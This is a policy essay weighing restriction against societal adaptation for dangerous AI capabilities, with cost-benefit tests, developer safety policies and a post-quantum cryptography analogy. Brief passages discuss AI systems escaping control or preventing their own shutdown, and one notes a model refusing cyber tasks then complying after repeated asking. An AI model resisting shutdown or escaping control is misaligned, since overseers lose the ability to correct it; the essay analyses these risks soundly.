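A developer that waits can still publish a model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the reason decisions before release matter so much. It also describes how hard those decisions have become. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge, and other developers' open models did about as well.

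Under the marginal risk test, the similar scores of those other models are a reason to release. Commey calculates the marginal effect separately for each group. A release adds most for people who would otherwise have had no substitute. At Commey's illustrative rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would have found a substitute within a year. Casual misusers mostly would not have looked for one, so they gain nearly the full capability from a release.

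Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

- Publishing weights with removable safeguards came out best in 44% of them.
- Giving defenders a head start before publication was best in 31%.
- Keeping the model behind a controlled service was best in 18%.
- Publishing with minimal restrictions was best in 7%.

The controlled service won 2.5% of the time when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38% when it was in the highest. Commey chose the ranges instead of measuring them, and changing them shifts the percentages a good deal, so the results show only which facts matter. Irreversible losses can also happen with restricted models, for example if hackers break into the provider. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to wait while the risk is unclear and no equally capable model is public, but a weak one afterwards.

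### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Both camps judge a technology by whether it favours attack or defence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a technology that favours defence should spread widely and that a catastrophic one that favours attack should not. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to measure the balance in each field. The camps disagree about where that balance lies. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated bug-finding favours defenders and note that Google already uses language models to test open-source software. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an infrastructure operator has to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that was overlooked.

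Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the optimistic results assume companies invest in defence. If a defender invests nothing, an attacker who invests even a little has the advantage. Mozilla fits the optimistic account and a water company without security staff fits the pessimistic one, although attackers may use the same AI model against both.

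In biology, supporters of restriction and supporters of adaptation are partly discussing different stages of defence. AI can help prevent attacks by helping companies recognise dangerous DNA orders, but it doesn't remove the months or years needed to test and manufacture a treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance uncertain and current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested", so the evidence doesn't yet settle the disagreement.

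### Whether adaptation excuses reckless release

If a capability will spread anyway, its developer can claim that publishing it does no harm and that protecting people is society's job. The developer has a commercial reason to believe this. Commey notes that open release can win customers and undercut a competitor's product, while the harms of misuse fall on people the developer never has to compensate.

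Toner rejects this use of the argument, and criticises opponents of nonproliferation who stop after showing that it won't work, because the danger remains. Expecting a capability to spread within six months doesn't justify releasing it today, since defenders would lose six months to prepare. Most adaptation measures cost AI companies nothing, so they give those companies no incentive to be careful. That incentive would have to come from testing before release and liability for careless developers, both of which are compatible with heavy spending on adaptation.

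### Whether restriction concentrates power

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would reduce competition and leave only those companies' researchers with the access needed for safety research. In their reply to Thompson, they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models nearly fits all three descriptions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of such measures where they would stop, for instance whether they would require approval for every model or limit where AI researchers may travel.

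The US government has responded to bombings with both restraint and overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. In contrast, the FBI surveillance that grew after terrorists took up dynamite became a lasting part of American government.

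Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a monopoly. They argue against a single government project to build superintelligence and prefer liability to a licensing system for models. Their chip controls would still give the authorising body a great deal of power, because it could switch off any chip that needs regular authorisation to run.

Giving defenders access first has a milder form of the problem. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which supports the approach, acknowledges that favouring some defenders may raise competition concerns and that independent researchers, who often have no institution to vouch for them, could lose out. It says companies should be open about how they choose defenders. Adaptation can also concentrate power if thousands of public bodies come to depend on one company's subsidised security tools.

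### When progress is very fast

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and speed up progress tenfold. A defence that takes two years to build would then have to anticipate twenty years of progress at the old rate. Restriction would do little better, because officials would have almost no time to test each model and decide what to withhold. Toner concedes that adaptation might well fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

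Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence here. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks a decisive lead, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through strikes on data centres. These threats might slow the most dangerous projects without a treaty, but a state that misjudged a rival's project could start a wider conflict.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be spread over a longer period because organisations move slowly. Some of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and more technical experts in government, would help in almost any future, even if this prediction is wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their reasoning a non sequitur but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders can't safely slow down while their adversaries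 speed up.

### Loss of control

Toner limits the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case. Loss of control would come first from the most advanced systems, so Toner's objections to holding back a fixed capability don't apply to that risk. For frontier systems, Toner is open to chip export controls and to hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

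Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning one that research might show to be zero. They think stronger infrastructure and better computer security would protect people from a misbehaving AI system as well as from criminals. But they concede that some of their proposals, including open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to pursue those proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that one person could cause a disaster by releasing a capable agent without safeguards, in which case it would be too late to change course.

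Adaptation could still make a runaway AI system easier to contain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that containment might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which would itself hurt people. If hospitals and payment systems could run without that infrastructure for a while, officials could shut it down sooner. This would ease Hendrycks and colleagues' worry that economies will come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. The 2026 paper calls such measures highly tractable, which seems optimistic given how slowly governments have funded simpler ones.

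*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds that existing resilience will weaken as AI systems become more capable and people give them more permissions in important settings. Preparing to shut a system down also helps little if the system has already found a way to prevent it.

### Agreement on short delays

Both camps, Toner included, support delaying the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited time. Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and see voluntary government testing before release as a modest intervention that could give defenders time. With Bommasani, they write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". Hendrycks and colleagues want policymakers to use the time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, and Toner also lists both as defences.

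Toner suspects the two sides disagree less than they appear to in public. When pressed, many advocates of nonproliferation turn out to want a delay of a year or two, and to worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists. Toner thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and that doing so makes them seem to demand permanent controls on everyone.

The sharpest remaining disagreement is over biology. Hendrycks and colleagues would forbid anyone to publish a model with an expert virologist's skills, however strong society's defences are. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose restrictions on open-weight models and would focus on the steps an attacker has to take after consulting a model, such as ordering DNA and obtaining dangerous materials. Toner supports delaying open release but expects such a model to become widely available eventually, and wants defences in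 place before then.

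## Comparing the cases: what evidence should trigger a shift

The table compares the six cases on five measures.

| Case | Availability outside the control | Cost to honest users | Adaptation lead time | Worst plausible damage per event | Remaining chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | 805 foreign products from 35 countries by 1999 | High: weak encryption abroad, lost sales, flaws that surfaced in 2015 | Nearly three years for police codebreaking money just to reach a spending bill | Police or spies miss a deadly plot | Makers of browsers, phones and messaging services |
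| Voice cloning | Cheap commercial service at once; open model within ten months | Low for most people, high for patients who have lost their speech | At least 29 months for banks to give up voiceprints | €95 million sent in one fraud | Banks, phone companies, hosted cloning services |
| Downloadable language models | Best open model about three months behind | High for hospitals, banks and researchers that run their own models | Depends on the misuse | Depends on the misuse | Hosting firms, cloud companies, chip exports, future releases |
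| Vulnerability-finding models | Open models four to seven months behind | High: most defenders had no access | Weeks for firms fixing their own code, years for volunteer-run software | Long failure of power, water or hospitals | Developers' accounts, software makers' updates |
| Sexual deepfakes | Open models since 2022 | Low, though platforms may remove some lawful images | A year from the US law to the removal duty | Lasting harm to one person, repeated across many victims | App stores, search engines, platforms, model-sharing sites |
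| Biological weapons | Unmeasured; one open model matches a guarded one in general ability | High for virologists and vaccine researchers | About a year for DNA screening, ten or more for indoor air | Millions of deaths | DNA suppliers, training data, new laboratory measurements |

In every case, people outside the rule's reach already had a comparable tool or could expect one within months, though this is least certain for biology, because nobody has published the test that would show it. Availability alone should not decide when to drop a restriction. By that standard, governments should have dropped nearly all of these by now, yet they have tightened the rules on sexual deepfakes, where open models have been around for four years. That is defensible, because a ban on nudify tools barely affects honest users and still stops people who won't go to much trouble.

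Defences were usually late. Banks still accepted voiceprints long after anyone could download a cloning model, and the United States still has no compulsory DNA screening 21 months after OpenAI's forecast about biology. Mozilla and other companies that used Mythos Preview on their own code are the main exception, because nobody else had to act.

The cases differ most in how much the restriction harms honest users and in how bad a single event could be. Export rules kept strong encryption from the people it would mainly have protected. In biology, a small group of scientists loses access, and one successful attack could kill millions.

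Downloadable language models are hard to place in the table because publishing the weights distributes many capabilities at once. Two of their entries therefore have to read "depends on the misuse". A government has to consider phishing, hacking and virology separately. It may then have to base its decision about the whole release on the most dangerous of them, unless the developer kept that subject out of the training data.

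### A test for keeping a restriction

A restriction is worth keeping as long as

*s* × *D* > *C*

A restriction is worth keeping while the damage it still prevents each month exceeds its monthly cost, which falls mostly on honest users. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse would do $50 million of damage a month without the restriction, and that the restriction costs $10 million a month. If it still prevents 60% of the misuse, it saves $30 million a month and should stay. At 15% it saves $7.5 million, less than it costs. The break-even point is 20%.

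The share falls as substitutes spread. Suppose the restriction would stop 90% of misuse if nobody could get the capability elsewhere, and that a fraction *q* of the people it stops can in fact do so. Then

*s* = 0.9 × (1 − *q*)

The restriction prevents 60% of misuse when a third of misusers have a substitute, and 15% when five in six do. It stops being worthwhile once that fraction, *q*, reaches about 78%. The release of an equivalent open model does not immediately raise *q* to 100%, because casual misusers often won't look for it, so the first such release is weak evidence for lifting a limit.

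The share of misuse that a restriction still prevents has to be measured by damage, because counting incidents can also mislead. Suppose the most capable tenth of misusers do 90% of the damage, and all of them have switched to an open model. The restriction still stops the other nine-tenths of misusers, so it looks excellent by a count of people. But it prevents only 10% of the damage, or $5 million a month, and fails the test.

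Delayed harms also belong in *C*. The 40-bit and 512-bit options that American companies built to comply with the export rules endangered web users 15 years after the rules changed, and nobody in 1999 could have estimated that harm. A restriction that weakens shared software should therefore have to meet a higher standard than one that only closes some accounts.

### A separate test for funding a defence

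Suppose a $200 million programme would halve the damage. Without a restriction, the programme would save $25 million a month and pay for itself in eight months. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the restriction passes its own test.

But the restriction and the defence affect each other's value. While a restriction prevents 60% of the misuse, the remaining damage is $20 million a month. The defence halves that, saving $10 million a month, so the programme pays for itself in 20 months, which is still good for a defence that lasts for years. Once the defence works, unrestricted damage falls to $25 million a month, and the restriction has to prevent 40% of the misuse, rather than 20%, to be worth keeping. A good defence therefore lets a government drop the restriction sooner.

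Timing matters more than the payback period. If a capability takes six months to spread after it first appears and the defence takes 14 months to build, funding has to start eight months before the capability appears. A government that waits for the first demonstration leaves people without the defence for eight months after the capability has spread. At $25 million of avoidable damage a month, the wait costs $200 million, as much as the defence.

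Starting early means acting on a forecast that may be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that it is right. Funding at once costs $200 million either way. Waiting costs nothing if the forecast is wrong and $400 million if it is right, because the government then pays for both the defence and the avoidable damage. Early funding is cheaper on average when *p* is above one half. If half of the money would do good even without the new threat, as better ventilation does by cutting ordinary flu, the threshold drops to one third. Officials can lower it further by paying for a defence in stages, since designs, tests and supplier contracts usually cost much less than installation.

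Forecasts should guide when to fund defences, and measured availability should guide when to lift limits. The evidence needs to differ because funding a defence too early wastes some money, while lifting a limit too early can be permanent if a developer then publishes the weights. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which waits for harm to appear. Proactive adaptation is better whenever a defence takes longer to put in place than the capability takes to spread.

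### Rare catastrophes and other failures of the model

The test assumes somebody can look up *D*. For fraud, that is roughly possible because victims report losses every month. For an engineered pandemic, the damage is zero in almost every month, and the average depends on a probability nobody knows.

If an attack would cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a month when the monthly chance of an attack is 0.001%, and $1 billion when it is 0.1%. A restriction that prevents 60% of the risk is worth $6 million a month at the lower probability and $600 million at the higher one. If the restriction costs $10 million a month, whether it is worth the cost depends on a guess about the probability. At the higher probability, even a restriction that prevents only 15% of the risk is worth $150 million a month, far more than it costs.

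A record of 36 months without an attack would be weak evidence that the risk is low. It would rule out, with 95% confidence, only monthly chances above about 8%, which is 80 times the higher figure in the example.

The formula also assumes that each attempt adds separately and equally to the total, which is false for biological attacks once many groups can carry one out. A restriction that scores 50% in the formula may then be worth very little. The case for restricting early is therefore strongest in biology, though we also have the least reason to expect restrictions there to keep working.

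For threats of this kind, officials could decide in advance which defences must be working before a limit lapses, such as compulsory DNA screening that catches covert test orders. Until then, they would keep the limit as long as it still stops a meaningful number of people and the burden on honest users is tolerable. Anthropic's loosening of its biology filters in August suggests that developers can greatly reduce this burden without lifting the limit.

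The model has two other weaknesses, unrelated to catastrophe. It requires all effects to be measured in dollars, and any dollar value placed on the humiliation of someone whose classmates share a fake nude of them would be arbitrary. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A restriction might pass the test even if small companies bear all the costs and banks get all the benefits. A government may reasonably reject such a restriction or compensate the losers.

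### What to measure, and who should judge

The table turns the two tests into evidence that a government could collect.

| Evidence | Decision | How to measure it | Who should judge | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability is on its way | Fund a defence | Tests of unreleased closed models; uplift trials | A public testing body with access before release | Later tests show slower progress, so officials stop the remaining instalments |
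| An equally capable model is available outside the control | Loosen a limit | The same dangerous tasks, run on the best open and closed models | AISI, CAISI or a similar body | The gap widens, or leading open developers stop publishing |
| Attackers have switched to substitutes | Loosen a limit | The share of losses in investigated cases that involved uncontrolled models | Police and cyber agencies, in published figures | Investigators trace new attacks to accounts on the controlled model |
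| Honest users lose more than expected | Loosen or redesign a limit | Samples of blocked requests; refused and waiting applicants | An outside auditor with the developer's records | Better filters or faster vetting |
| A defence works in practice | Loosen a limit that was waiting for it | Covert test orders; patches installed; simulated frauds | The regulator of the sector concerned | A failed retest, or a cut in the defence's budget |
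| The worst plausible event is larger or smaller than assumed | Either | New uplift trials; structured expert forecasts | An independent panel | A better trial |

The availability test is the best developed, because AISI already runs it for cyber skills. AISI also records what tasks cost. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A test that measures only skill can therefore miss when a restriction stops working, because attackers may prefer a weaker but much cheaper substitute. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after being asked a few more times, which is a reason to give refusals by open models no weight.

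AISI warns that its cyber results can't support conclusions about other capabilities, so a government that wanted to loosen limits in biology would need a separate measurement. Publishing that measurement carries some risk, because naming a dangerous open model also shows attackers which one to download. The testers could publish whether a threshold has been passed and share the details only with decision-makers.

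Evidence about which models attackers use is the scarcest kind in the table and probably the most useful. No agency has published it for the autumn 2026 attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether those attacks weaken the case for restricting closed models or strengthen the case for vetting their users.

The people who judge whether the evidence justifies a shift should not gain from a particular answer. A developer profits from release, an intelligence agency benefits from a ban on whatever hinders it, and a security company sells more when people are frightened. The encryption controls went wrong partly because the agencies that wanted them didn't have to consider whether encryption was available abroad. An outside body should hold the evidence, set a deadline for its answer and publish its reasons as far as it safely can.

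Restrictions could also expire by default, perhaps after six months, unless officials showed that they still passed the test. This would answer much of Toner's objection to controls with no end date. Where a catastrophe is possible, restrictions should instead stay until the chosen defences exist. Because the open-model lag jumps with each release, it would be sensible to require two successive measurements before acting on it.

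Officials can also loosen restrictions in stages, starting with steps that can be undone. A developer can admit more vetted users, then open its hosted service to everyone, and only then publish the weights. If misuse rises after either of the first two steps, the developer can close accounts. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, so it should require much stronger evidence.

### Clauses about what rivals do

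Some AI companies have written down what would make them change their safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The framework remains in force, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators in California and the EU, calls it the foundation of the company's approach.

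The clause responds to the right kind of evidence, an actual release instead of a prediction, and the check on overall risk is a version of the marginal risk test. It still has gaps:

- It doesn't distinguish a rival's closed service from published weights. The rival can fix a badly guarded service next week, at which point attackers lose their substitute and OpenAI's looser safeguards become the weak point.
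- OpenAI judges its own case. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.
- Nothing in the announcement commits OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival tightens up or withdraws its model.

A clause requiring a developer to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's limits how far standards can fall. If every developer had such a clause, none would drop below the least careful one, but that developer would set the level for all.

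According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

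In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. That is a fair description of what Anthropic gave up, but the written commitments about competitors mostly run in the direction of more caution:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
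| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here refers to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, so the first two rows don't cover ordinary misuse. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against its models helping with known biological weapons, whatever competitors do.

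OpenAI has to establish that the world has changed before it loosens its safeguards, whereas Anthropic is bound to delay only if it can establish facts about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay in place, while Anthropic has no obligation to delay, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic has more outside scrutiny, since external reviewers can read unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can ask for such a review.

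A rival's release can be a good reason to relax restrictions against misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model can use the rival's unguarded one instead. But one company's unsafe system doesn't make another's less likely to escape control and cause a disaster. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. A policy of relaxing restrictions after a rival's release therefore makes sense for misuse of a fixed capability but is hard to justify for the most advanced systems, except by the separate argument that a careful company does more good by continuing to compete.

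Neither company's clause ties loosening restrictions to any defence. Anthropic comes closest by promising, for models that could help design new biological weapons, to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. A clause could go further and require the developer to warn the most exposed organisations and wait a fixed time before loosening any restriction.

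### Retiring encryption keys by a published date

Cryptographers have long used the funding test's approach. They forecast when attackers will be able to break a method, publish a date for abandoning it, and give everyone years to switch to another.

RSA is a widely used public-key system. Each published key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Longer numbers are harder to factor, and researchers track progress with a public list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896.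 Weis (2026) published the two primes in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the work ran on idle graphics chips, and the 2,048-bit keys in common use remain out of reach of conventional computers.

The next RSA key length to consider is 1,024 bits, once the normal size. Weis thinks that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips could now break such keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to factor these keys and to forge signatures made with them using less computation. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's encryption standards, had told federal agencies to stop signing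 with RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits by the end of 2013. Organisations that met that deadline had nothing to do in September 2026, but those still running old equipment are in trouble.

The 2013 deadline worked because NIST could forecast progress from decades of records, the replacement was just a longer key, and the date came almost 13 years before the danger. The next change is harder because a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, would break RSA at every practical key length. Users therefore need new mathematics, known as post-quantum cryptography. NIST published the first main standards for it in August 2024. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, sets out NIST's plan for retiring the old methods.

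| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2030 | Sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum methods to set up shared keys |
| After 2030 | NIST discourages RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes |
| 2031 | Sensitive federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the old methods |

These dates come from Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) and Pogorelec's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). Pogorelec also reports NIST's estimate that earlier transitions of this kind took 10 to 20 years. Counted from August 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044 at that pace, so meeting the final deadline would require it to go about as fast as the quickest earlier ones.

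Work on a defence has to start even earlier when the data must stay secret for years, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting such messages. A medical record that must stay private for 20 years and crosses the internet in 2030 needs encryption that will hold until 2050. Planners therefore have to add the time the data must stay secret to the time the defence takes to build. The NSA also warned that owners may never be able to secure some of the equipment they buy today, so a machine bought this year could stay vulnerable for as long as it runs.

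Deadlines for adaptation have to change when forecasts do. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) follows the deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier ones. The sharpest revision came in early December 2026. On December 2 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to speed up. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had planned to move their own systems several years from now but will instead finish in the first half of 2027, three and a half years before the deadline for sensitive federal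 systems.

That deadline now looks late, although outsiders can't tell by how much. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, limited access to the findings and are withholding their methods. This is the most defensible kind of restriction, because the secret covers a specific danger, honest users lose almost nothing by not knowing it, and people can move to a replacement in the meantime. But outsiders have to trust two companies and a government about how urgent the move is. Officials who know the details could bring the 2030 deadline forward without revealing them, and any published deadline should come with a rule on who can do that and on what evidence.

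The replacement may have flaws too. On November 16 Anthropic shared results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. These results are separate from the weaknesses in the December statement. Two weeks later CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs a quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more computation than known attacks. The concern is that larger versions of the standards would gain quantum security much more slowly than experts had believed, and the panel expects others to improve the attack.

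CIRG comes close to the kind of judge that restrictions on AI models lack. The developer that made the discovery gave the evidence to outside specialists, who published a verdict in 14 days. They included a recommendation and the open question that could change it, which was whether better versions of the attack will make the standards easier to break in practice. The panel advised organisations to continue the transition, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old methods. It also advised them to build systems in which they can replace one scheme quickly, which Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls the real measure of readiness. Finally, it asked NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, so that users have alternatives if lattices fail.
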